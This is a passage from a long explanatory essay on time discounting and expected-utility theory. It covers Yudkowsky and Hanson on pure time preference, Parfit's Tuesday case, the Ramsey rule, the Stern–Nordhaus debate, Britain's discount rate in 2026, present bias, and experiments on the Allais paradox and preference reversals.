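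The conclusion about the far future still holds after the correction. Everything after year 1,000 contributes about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total. Between year 100 and year 200, utility quadruples while its weight falls by a factor of 1,024, and the gap widens with each later century. Expansion at a limited speed through ordinary space cannot keep up with a weight that halves at fixed intervals. The result might reverse if utility could itself grow exponentially, an exception the post credits to Carl Shulman. For example, if utility doubled every five years, its discounted value would double every ten, and the sum would be infinite.

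But the calculation shows what a given discount rate implies, and the result depends almost entirely on the rate. If the weight halves every thousand years instead of every ten, the same formula gives the first century about 0.005% of the total and the years after 3011 96.7%. An agent with either rate discounts exponentially, will never reverse a plan, and maximises expected utility. An agent that says it cares greatly about the year 3011 could have the slower rate. No theorem settles which rate people have, because that is a factual question.

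### Yudkowsky and Hanson on pure time preference

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument against discount rates applied only to pure time preference. He accepted giving less weight to later goods because of inflation, because the money could earn a return elsewhere, or because some catastrophe might prevent anyone from enjoying them. He rejected the idea that clean water for a poor family in 2008 is in itself 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009, and compared this kind of discounting to racial discrimination.

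Yudkowsky also showed how quickly a small discount rate compounds. At 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later. At the same rate, one person in 1600 is worth 1,226,786,652 people in 2008. He wrote that anyone who would not burn that many people alive to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake does not have a pure discount rate of 5%.

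The Bruno example is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that weights keep rising into the past. Someone can instead give most weight to the present and less to dates in either direction. Strotz noted that the weight of a date might drop to zero once it has passed. Such a person has no reason to burn anyone for Bruno, and since nobody can now affect the year 1600, she never faces a choice that would expose a conflict. But she can't claim that her ranking is impartial. She would have to accept that people in 1600 were equally entitled to give her almost no weight, which Yudkowsky expected his readers to dislike.

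The economist Robin Hanson defended discounting. He pointed out that people can still give the dead some of what they wanted, for instance by remembering and revering them, and that we mostly don't bother. We can therefore see without a time machine that we care little about our ancestors. People at different times have real conflicts over resources, and Hanson thought they should make deals in which we invest for our descendants and they agree to honour us. According to another participant, Hanson also thought that we know little about what future people will need and would often do better to pass resources on and let them decide.

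That last point is about how to help, and Yudkowsky could accept it. A dollar invested at 5% grows to about $131 in a century. If the return holds and the money reaches people living then, a project that gives them less than $131 for each dollar spent today is worse *for them* than a savings account, and someone with no pure time preference should reject it too. The real disagreement is over Hanson's remark about ancestors, but that remark is evidence about how much people care, and Yudkowsky's argument was about how much they should. Neither man appealed to the axioms of expected utility, which allow an agent to give 2008 and 2009 different weights.

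### Futures without an end

If the future might last forever, an agent that doesn't discount can't always compare outcomes by adding up their utilities. A utility of 1 every year and a utility of 2 every year both add up to infinity, so the sums don't show that the second future is better. This is one reason designers of artificial agents discount. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that may be immortal, and describe discounting as a way to avoid infinite utilities and make the agent value current rewards. They let the discount function change as the agent ages and work out which functions keep its plans stable.

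The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do rule out valuing outcomes by adding up undiscounted years when one of those outcomes has an infinite total. Suppose an agent prefers an endless good future to a century of good life, and prefers the century to nothing. By continuity, some gamble between the endless future and nothing must be exactly as good as the century. But if the endless future is worth infinity, any chance of it, however small, is also worth infinity and beats the century. No gamble is then exactly as good as the century, which violates continuity.

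The agent can still care a great deal about distant years. It might give a history with N good years a utility of N/(N + 1,000), which never exceeds 1 and doesn't depend on when those years come. This restores continuity, but every history with infinitely many good years then has a utility of 1, so losing one of them makes no difference. Or the agent might believe that the world has a 1% chance of ending each year. The expected number of further years is then 99, and the agent never has to compare infinite totals. Its weights on later years fall by 1% a year, like a discounter's, but only because those years may never happen.

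Another repair is to compare running totals and call one future better if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. By this method, 2, 1, 1, 1, … beats 1, 1, 1, 1, … by a steady margin of 1. The method does not rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the first total alternates between being one ahead and being level. This leaves a gap in the agent's preferences, though perhaps a tolerable one.

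The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* presents the choice as an ethical dilemma. Without discounting, a planner could justify ruining one generation for a tiny gain in every later period, since an endless series of tiny gains outweighs any single loss. If the planner discounts, every generation counts, but later ones count for less. The dilemma is real, but discounting can also justify great harm to later generations. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a gain of 0.02 today outweighs a loss of 1 in every year from the 400th onwards. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, remark that Koopmans's conditions seem compelling but lead to "hard-to-justify outcomes".

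### Indifference to future Tuesdays

On the view described so far, an agent may care about the future as much or as little as it likes, if it is consistent. The philosopher Derek Parfit denied this. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and pain on a Tuesday will hurt him as much as pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational because the distinction between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary.

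The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her two interpretations of the case. In one, he begins to care about Tuesday's pain at midnight, when Tuesday starts. He has already booked a painful operation for that day, and he will now do anything to get out of it. He is then like the woman who changes her mind in year 10, and someone who finds him irrational may be reacting to the conflict between his earlier and later selves.

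In the other interpretation, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy, and imagines that a strange evolutionary history has made him feel detached from pain one day a week, as a monk might from the heat of burning coals. He is calm during the operation and has no regrets on Wednesday. He no longer seems obviously irrational when described in this much detail.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy is no longer an example of what Parfit described. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could notice that pain no longer bothered him and infer that it was Tuesday. His Tuesday pains feel different, so he may just prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer. We can test this by offering him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering would come from a machine that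 reproduces the whole experience and makes him believe it is Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he has the indifference Parfit described and looks as irrational as before.

The test shows that Street's defence depended heavily on Indy's calm. But the final verdict relies on intuition, and someone who shares Street's view can accept that the man who picks Tuesday is bizarre without accepting that he has made a mistake. Expected utility theory does not help Parfit here. If the man's weights are fixed to the calendar, with zero for every Tuesday, he is time consistent and nobody can exploit him by waiting for the day to come. Anyone who calls him irrational needs a standard for what is worth caring about, just as Broome needed one for deciding which outcomes count as different.

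If there is such a standard, pure time preference could also fail it. John Rawls, following Henry Sidgwick, held that an event's place in time is no reason in itself to care more or less about it. A defender of discounting can answer that caring less about an event because it is later is less arbitrary than caring less because it falls on a Tuesday. A common argument is that I will share fewer memories, traits and plans with myself in forty years than with myself next week, so there will be less of me to benefit. According to *Rationality and Future Discounting*, this is roughly the best justification available, but its standard version supports only a form of discounting that leaves a person open to exploitation. The argument also covers only a person's concern for herself, so it gives her no reason to care less about one stranger's clean water in 2009 than about another stranger's in 2008.

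Parfit's kind of criticism applies to the reasons behind a concern, so we can't tell whether it applies to an agent just because the agent says it cares more about the year 3011 than about tomorrow. If the agent expects far more people to be alive then, and counts each of them equally with people today, its concern is impartial. If it would care just as much about an empty universe because the year is 3011, it is open to the same criticism as the Tuesday man. Both agents could truthfully state the same preference, so an observer would have to ask why they hold it, or what they would prefer if the population were different.

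## What savings, interest rates and surveys show about concern for the future

PhilGoetz took his discount rate from investment returns. Another participant in the 2011 discussion asked why he was so sure that investors' behaviour reflected what they valued for its own sake.

### Two investors who make the same trades

Suppose Ann and Ben can both double their money every ten years. Ann's concern for the future halves every ten years, while Ben cares only about a library that he wants to endow a century from now. Both will want at least $200 in ten years to give up $100 today. Money in ten years is worth half as much to Ann (if her utility is proportional to money). Ben wants $200 because $100 invested now and $200 invested in ten years will both grow to $102,400 by the time the library opens.

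The commenter who replied to PhilGoetz described two hypotheses of this kind and thought that neither quite fitted real people, though the second was closer to plausible. Ann's discounting is intrinsic, because she values later years themselves less, while Ben's is instrumental, because he prefers early money only as a means to something later. Their choices between payments do not show which of them cares about the distant future.

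The same problem arises with less unusual investors. Someone who can borrow and lend freely at the market rate should rank payments by their current market value, regardless of when she plans to spend the money. Even a woman who wants to spend everything this week should choose $200 in ten years over $90 today, because she can sell the claim now for $100. An observer can learn something about the interest rate from her choice, but almost nothing about her patience.

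An observer could learn more if returns changed. If investments stopped growing, Ben would take $101 in ten years over $100 now, while Ann would still ask for $200. The commenter said that instrumental discounting generally lasts only as long as the investment opportunities that justify it. The observer could also look at what Ann and Ben spend, or ask them what the money is for. But the commenter suspected that people classify the same preference as intrinsic at one time and instrumental at another, so their answers might not be stable.

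PhilGoetz replied by repeating that only exponential discounting is consistent. This defends the shape of Ann's discounting but does not show that investors are like Ann, because Ben's plans are consistent too.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists separate some of the reasons for discounting with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the return on saving, ρ is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

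Suppose a society gives up a little consumption this year to have more next year. The extra consumption counts for less by ρ because it comes later, and by about ηg because the people who get it will be richer. The society gains by saving more if the return on saving, r, is higher than ρ + ηg, and by saving less if r is lower. When it is saving the best amount, r equals ρ + ηg.

A positive interest rate is therefore compatible with equal concern for every year. If ρ is 0, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, r is 2%. After a century of such growth, people are about seven times as rich, so an extra pound is worth about a seventh as much to them, although they matter just as much as people today. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, r would be −1%, and a pound would be worth more later than now.

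An investment that doubles in ten years returns about 7.2% a year. With growth of 2% and η at 1, that implies a ρ of 5.2%. But investors also demand higher returns for taking risks, so economists often use safer assets to estimate r. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives an average real return of about 1.8% on government bonds worldwide from 1900 to 2016. The same growth and η would then imply a ρ of −0.2%, as if people cared slightly more about later years than earlier ones. That is hard to believe, and another explanation is that people are unsure how fast consumption will grow, which the simple rule ignores. If they fear a slump, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the return on safe assets. Estimates of ρ from market returns therefore depend heavily on which asset one uses and how one allows for risk, even among people who agree about ethics.

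### Stern and Nordhaus

The choice of ρ became a public issue in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change for the British government recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended on a near-zero rate of pure time preference. Stern set ρ at 0.1%, above zero only because humanity might become extinct. With η at 1 and long-run growth of 1.3%, his discount rate for money was 1.4%. According to Drupp and colleagues, Nordhaus's long-term rate was 4.5%.

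| | Stern, 1.4% | Nordhaus, 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of a $1,000 loss in 100 years | $249 | $12 |
| Present value of a $1,000 loss in 200 years | $62 | $0.15 |

At Stern's rate, it is worth spending about twenty times as much today to prevent a loss a century from now. For a loss two centuries from now, the ratio is about four hundred.

Nordhaus argued that an economist who wants a model to match the real economy can't choose ρ and η independently. The return on capital and the growth rate are observable, but they fix only a combination of ρ and η. If r is 4.5% and g is 1.3%, for example, ρ must be 3.2% when η is 1, 1.9% when η is 2, and 0.6% when η is 3. Stern's ρ of 0.1% would also fit, with an η of about 3.4. Market returns therefore don't rule out equal concern for later generations. But they suggest that someone with this concern, if the formula describes her saving, must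 be very reluctant to sacrifice for people richer than herself. She would still discount money at 4.5%, so she would value the loss a century away at $12, as Nordhaus does.

Nordhaus also tested Stern's assumptions by imagining that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that under the review's assumptions it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it, and he called this absurd. A simpler calculation with the same ρ and η gives about 8%. When η is 1, losing 0.01% of consumption reduces utility by the same amount however rich people are, so only ρ reduces the weight of later losses. With a ρ of 0.1% a year, all the years after 2200 together count for about 820 years at full weight, and 820 × 0.01% is 8.2%. With a ρ of 1%, the answer falls to about 0.14%.

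Both figures look large for such a small yearly loss because the loss never ends. Someone who thinks all those people matter equally could accept the result, though she might doubt that anyone can predict the climate or the economy so far ahead. Koopmans, whose axioms imply impatience, warned against choosing ρ from principle alone before knowing what it implies, and Nordhaus used the example to support that warning. Checking the implications is a good way to test one's principles, and it doesn't require deferring to the market.

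The disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus resembles the one over words and deeds in the 2011 discussion. Stern set ρ by an ethical judgement, and Nordhaus fitted it to what people do with their money. The parallel is imperfect because Stern was saying how much later generations should count, not reporting how much he or anyone else cared about them. A person could therefore accept Nordhaus's view of what people prefer and still agree with Stern about what governments should do.

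Economists who use market behaviour must also decide whose behaviour to use. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues that economists who infer a government's preferences from returns on capital in effect give the government the preferences of capital owners. The paper bases this argument on a theory of growth in which the Ramsey rule describes how capitalists save. Economists who reject that theory can still accept that people with little wealth have little influence on market returns, and that people born in 2200 have none.

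Ethical judgement doesn't necessarily lead to Stern's figure either. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticised the review for ignoring agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume that allows people to give more weight to those close to them. They thought this was probably closer to how the public sees later generations, and it would justify discounting those generations' welfare. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was also sceptical of Stern's low rate, but argued that economists are much less sure than they seem about which interest rate to use for climate change.

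### What experts recommend

In a 2014 survey, Drupp and colleagues approached 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 gave figures. The most common answer for ρ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. About 38% chose a figure between 0 and 0.1%, which is roughly Stern's position. The highest answer was 8%.

The experts disagreed less about the discount rate that governments should use for money. The median recommendation was 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. When asked how much weight governments should give to justice towards later generations and to expected financial returns, 80% gave some weight to both, and the median weight on justice was 70%. Those who would rely entirely on returns recommended rates about two percentage points higher than those who would rely entirely on justice.

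The experts' statements were also inconsistent with the simple Ramsey rule. Drupp and colleagues put each person's own figures for ρ, η and g into the formula and got a median rate of 3% and a mean of 3.5%, but the same people had recommended a median of 2% and a mean of 2.3%. Many commented that the formula omits factors such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of natural environments, and those who mentioned these factors recommended lower rates. So anyone who had asked them only about the components would have overestimated the rate they wanted. An observer who builds a utility function from answers to separate questions can make the same mistake by combining them with a formula the person doesn't use.

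### The British discount rate in 2026

Official discount rates also combine ethical judgements with market evidence. Before 2003, according to HM Treasury, the British government based its rate on the return money would earn in the private sector. It then adopted 3.5%, based on the Ramsey rule, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for the risk of catastrophe.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) advised the Treasury to cut its discount rate to 3% for the first 30 years. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the Treasury would do so. The recommended rate falls to 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. Under this schedule, a £1,000 loss a century from now has a present value of about £78, compared with £51 under the old schedule.

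Someone might take this as a sign that Britain now cares more about later generations, but Freeman and Groom left pure time preference at 0.5%. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, raised η from 1 to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5% because the economy might suffer a rare disaster. This gives

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded the result up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, and added 1% for the risk of a typical public project. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from the allowance for disasters.

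One of Freeman and Groom's comparisons was with British government bonds that protect investors against inflation, which returned slightly over 2%. The ethical and market approaches now nearly agree on the safe rate. But in recent years the bonds had returned much less than the official rate, which Freeman and Groom attribute partly to the Bank of England's bond purchases. Those purchases are unlikely to have made the British public more patient, which is another reason not to read market rates as a direct measure of concern for the future. Freeman and Groom also report that good estimates of society's pure time preference are scarce.

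### Lives saved now and later

Researchers can also ask people directly how much they value future benefits. In 1994 the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney published surveys in which Americans chose between a programme that would save lives now and one that would save more lives years later. The answers implied that respondents valued a life saved decades from now much less than one saved today.

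Asking people to compare saving lives now with saving lives later is a better guide to pure time preference than an interest rate, because an extra pound is worth less to richer people but a longer life presumably isn't. However, respondents may doubt that the later programme will work, or expect medical advances to make it unnecessary. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance each year of either happening should want about 2.7 lives saved 100 years from now for each life saved today, even if she values all of them equally.

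In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick showed that survey answers about the value of present and future lives depend on the wording. Some wordings implied steep discounting, and others implied little or none. A respondent choosing between programmes that save lives now or later may think mainly about which is more likely to succeed. When asked whether a death in a hundred years is as bad as a death next year, she may think about the two people who die and say yes, and she can be sincere in both answers.

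The question about deaths removes the doubt about whether the programme will work, but it doesn't ask respondents to give anything up, and "equally bad" is a respectable answer. The choice between programmes is closer to what Savage recommended, but the answer depends on the respondent's forecasts as well as her values. An interviewer could tell respondents that both programmes are certain to work, but they might not believe it. The sensitivity to wording also fits Slovic's suggestion that people construct some preferences when asked. Few people have had to compare lives a century apart, so many respondents may have had no definite discount rate before they were asked.

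### People who say they save too little

People have much more experience of planning for their own old age. In a 2002 study, James Choi and colleagues surveyed employees about their retirement savings and compared the answers with what the employees later did. Many said they were saving too little. Some planned to raise their contributions soon, but few of those employees did.

The pension records are better evidence of how people respond to paperwork than of how much they care about their old age. These employees could keep the same contribution rate by doing nothing, but had to fill out a form to change it. Someone who trusted their behavior over their statements would conclude that they were content with what they saved and only thought they ought to save more. If the employer had started everyone at a higher rate and most had left it alone, an observer could have inferred from the same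 inertia that they were patient.

A slight preference for the present can explain a long delay. Economists often represent present bias by multiplying all utility after today by a factor β, which is below 1 for someone who gives the present extra weight. Suppose a woman finds filling out a retirement savings form as unpleasant as losing $10, and each day she puts it off costs her 2 cents in retirement income. Let β be 0.99. Filling it out today is as bad as losing $10. Filling it out tomorrow is as bad as losing $10.02, but today she counts that as only 0.99 × $10.02 = $9.92, so she decides to do it tomorrow. She faces the same choice each day and puts it off again. After ten years, she has lost $73 in retirement income by putting off a task she finds as unpleasant as losing $10.

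She meant it each time she said she would fill in the form, but she mispredicted what she would do the next day. If she had foreseen ten years of delay, she would have filled it in at once. Her behaviour shows a 1% preference for the present and a poor forecast of her own conduct, rather than a lack of concern about retirement.

Experimenters have tried to measure present bias (β) by having people divide money or tasks between dates. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined estimates from many of these experiments in 2021 and found present bias on average, though the estimates varied widely between studies. Whether people were dividing money or something else explained part of the variation. This may be because participants can borrow or save money outside the laboratory, so their choices about payments need not reflect when they want to consume. They can't move an hour of dull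 work to another day as easily.

Choices about small sums can imply discount rates that nobody could apply to a whole life. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, people on average wanted $20 in a month in place of $15 now. At that monthly rate, $15 now would be worth about $474 in a year. They may have doubted that they would be paid, or found a month's wait annoying whatever the sum, so it would be unreasonable to extend their monthly rate to the year 3011.

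### Impatience without indifference

People may also neglect later events because they can't imagine them clearly. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson 2022) compares this to a driver who thinks a pothole ahead is small and sees too late that it is large. She hits it because she misjudged its size, so hitting it doesn't show that she was indifferent to a future bump.

Their model describes an agent that is perfectly patient but has to estimate how good later events will be. It forms a mental picture of each event, which is accurate on average but less reliable the further away the event is. It combines this picture with what it knows about events of that kind, and gives the picture less weight when it is less reliable. If the variance of the errors increases in proportion to the delay t, the weight on the picture is

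D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the errors at a delay of one period, divided by the variance in how good such events really are.

Suppose α is 0.1 a year and holidays have an average utility of 1. For a holiday ten years away, the agent gives half the weight to its mental picture and half to that average. If the holiday will really have a utility of 3, the agent's estimate is 2 on average. If it will have a utility of −1, the estimate is 0 on average. Distant events therefore look closer to average than they will be. When the average for events of that kind is zero, the agent chooses as if it multiplied each later utility by D(t), so an observer would think that it discounts. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting.

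When α is 1, the weights match those of the woman who planned to wait for 150 units of utility in year 11 but then took 100 in year 10. On the earlier account, she cared more about rewards that were closer in time. A patient agent with poor foresight would, on average, make the same choices. In year 0, it can't foresee either reward clearly. By year 10, it sees the 100 clearly but still underestimates the 150.

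The two explanations differ over whether she would want to bind herself in advance. Someone who knows she will be tempted has a reason to lock her savings away, whereas someone with poor foresight expects to know more later and would rather keep her options open. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people will act more patiently when they have more experience with a kind of choice, or more time to think about it. They cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging. In another study, teaching older workers about the benefits of claiming their state pension later reduced early retirement by four percentage points.

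These findings support the idea that poor foresight causes some apparent impatience, but they don't show how much. Time to think might also help someone resist temptation, and Gabaix and Laibson accept that present bias and ordinary discounting exist alongside the mechanism in their model. Better forecasts probably wouldn't solve the problem of someone who pays for a savings account she can't withdraw from.

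For very distant years, the form of the weights matters a great deal. With α at 0.1 a year, the as-if weight on an event a thousand years away is 1/101, or about 1%. Under PhilGoetz's assumption that the weight halves every ten years, it is less than 10⁻³⁰. The 1% also reflects how little the agent can foresee, so reliable information about the year 3011 would raise it. But nobody alive today will live to a time close to that year, as the woman does with year 10. A person who valued the year 3011 as much as the present might still do very little about it, and her savings would look much like those of someone who didn't care.

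## How people differ from the idealised agent

An idealised agent has a utility function even if nobody can work it out from the agent's savings, but a real person may not have one. If her choices break the axioms, no utility function fits all of them, so even an observer who knew everything she had ever said and done would have to decide which statements and choices to treat as her preferences.

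### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility theory. Savage used a version in dollars, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, repeat. A person first chooses between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2, and then between Gamble 3 and Gamble 4. We can picture each gamble as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

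| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4. Write u₀, u₁ and u₂ for the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

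u₁ > 0.1u₂ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.1u₂ + 0.01u₀

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, she must have

0.1u₂ + 0.9u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.1u₂ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁

These two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so even extreme caution about money can't explain her choices. The choices violate the independence axiom. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble she picks, so they should not affect her choice. The two pairs are identical on the other eleven tickets, so she should choose the same way in both.

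Savage first preferred Gambles 1 and 4. After setting out the tickets in a table like this one, he changed his mind about the second pair and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Another person could look at the same table and keep her choices. She might say that drawing ticket 1 would be worse in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4, because she would have given up a certain $500,000. If we count "nothing, after giving up a certain fortune" as a separate outcome, a utility function fits her choices. For example, it could assign 0 to plain nothing, −2 to nothing after giving up a certain fortune, 1 to $500,000 and 1.2 to $2,500,000. As with describing the polite guest's apple as the last one, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count.

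### How robust the pattern is

Whether the Allais pattern appears depends on the details of the gambles. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called the pattern "fragile". It is likely when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and it reverses under some conditions.

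*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people choose more carefully when a lot of real money is at stake, using 955 students in Nairobi. The study kept Allais's probabilities and made the top prize five times the middle one. The middle prize was either 100 Kenyan shillings or 10,000, the median participant's monthly income. Students who played for real money made only one of the two choices, so that neither choice could affect the other. If everyone obeyed the independence axiom, the safer option should have been equally popular in both choices.

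| Stakes | Chose safer option, first pair | Chose safer option, second pair | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Small, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Large, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

Larger stakes made the violations more common. Asking these students about large sums would have been a better guide to what they would do with a month's income at stake than watching them gamble with small sums. Their hypothetical answers were still imperfect, because in the second pair they underestimated how cautious they would be.

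Researchers disagree more about a simpler pattern, the common ratio effect, which Allais also described. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both chances are divided by four, most prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. An agent that obeys the independence axiom would not change its preference in this way.

Christina McGranaghan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that random errors can look like a weaker form of the common ratio effect. Suppose an agent obeys the axioms and is choosing between two prizes. The first is certain, the second is risky, and the first is better by 0.1 units of expected utility. If the chance of winning each prize is cut to a quarter, the difference falls to 0.025, so a random error is more likely to reverse the choice. Under a common model of errors, the agent might choose the first prize 73% of the time in the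 original pair and 56% in the reduced pair. Instead of asking people to choose, McGranaghan and colleagues asked how large the first prize in each pair would have to be to be exactly as good as the second, and found no systematic effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) that such valuations can mislead too, and propose a stricter test of choices. They count the effect only if most choices favour the first prize in one pair and its rival in the other. In the example, errors lower 73% to 56% but can't push it below half. Of 143 earlier experimental designs, nearly four-fifths showed the effect on the looser test. On the stricter one, 41% showed it and 7% showed the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments the figures were 10% each, perhaps because those experiments used a wider range of prizes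 and probabilities.

The stricter test can still give a false result when applied to a group. Suppose two-thirds of a group slightly prefer the $3,000 prize, always take it when it is certain, and pick at random when both chances are small. The rest always choose the $4,000 prize. Then 67% choose the $3,000 in the first pair and only 33% in the second, although everyone's underlying preferences satisfy the axioms. Experimenters have probably found real violations, but nobody can say precisely how common they are without a theory of how people make errors.

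### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the Allais choices, one method of finding out what people want gives answers that don't fit together. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that two methods can also give opposite rankings of the same two bets. One of their pairs was roughly as follows:

- a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1;
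- a long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50.

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safe bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, named a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 73% of participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Suppose a woman chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.80 and the long shot for no less than $5. Her preferences are circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot at $5, and prefers $5 to the $3.80 at which she values the safe bet. An observer would infer from her choice that the safe bet has the higher utility, but from her prices that the long shot does.

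The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that preference reversals did not matter for economics. They thought people might have been careless because nothing was at stake, or might have named high prices out of a habit of bargaining. They controlled for these explanations and others, but the reversals persisted. If anything, reversals were more common when participants played for real money.

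In the paid sessions, both the choice and the price had consequences, so relying on behaviour instead of stated preferences would not have resolved the conflict between the two rankings. A strict believer in revealed preference has to accept both rankings or explain why one kind of behaviour is better evidence than the other.

Grether and Plott used the random-price procedure, which is sure to reward truthful pricing of gambles only for people who obey the independence axiom. Some of the reversals they found could therefore have been further violations of that axiom rather than conflicts between two rankings. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman avoided this problem with a different design, and traced most reversals to people pricing the long shot too high. This is probably because someone asked to name a sum of money starts from the $16 she could win and does not adjust down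 far enough. When she chooses, she pays more attention to her chance of winning. If so, her choice is the better guide to what she wants, because the form of the pricing question distorts her answer.

### Consistency scores

Someone who breaks an axiom in a problem designed to trip people up might still be fairly consistent in ordinary decisions. In 2014, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues measured this consistency in over a thousand Dutch adults. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, with the exchange rate between the accounts changing from round to round. The computer then paid out one of the two accounts, chosen with equal probability.

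Participants scored 0.88 on average on the efficiency index, where 1 means perfect consistency, so they may have wasted up to 12% of their budgets. Younger, richer and better-educated participants scored higher. Most participants therefore behaved roughly as if they had a utility function, though few fitted one exactly.

People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for other differences between households. There would be less reason to expect this link if inconsistency were just an unusual taste. The link suggests that low scorers make errors that also cost them money in daily life, although managing wealth may also improve people's scores by giving them practice at this kind of problem.

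A perfect score doesn't show that someone is choosing well. A man who puts everything into the first account in every round scores 1, because his choices fit a utility function that counts only that account. But in some rounds he takes an even chance of €20 when he could have had an even chance of €60. An ordinary liking for money doesn't explain this, and he most likely didn't understand the task.

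### Whether people think they have made a mistake

Savage decided that his first answer was an error. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would also regard their violations of the axioms as errors. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six axioms as simple rules, with coloured circles in place of gambles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to make the choice themselves. They then chose between actual gambles, many of which tend to lead people to break the rules. Finally, whenever participants had broken a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and their choices side by side and could change either, both or neither. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

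About 85% of participants selected each axiom. Only about 10% selected rules that prescribed the opposite, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, so they weren't just agreeing to everything. But people who had selected an axiom broke it as often as people who hadn't. When they saw the conflict, they responded as follows:

| Rule broken (number of violations) | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
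|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms (468) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity (41) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The opposite rules (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is weaker than average for independence, the axiom that the Allais choices violate. In a second experiment, run online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its absurd opposite equally often. Some people apparently change their choices to fit whatever rule they are shown, so a revision doesn't always show that a person has found an error.

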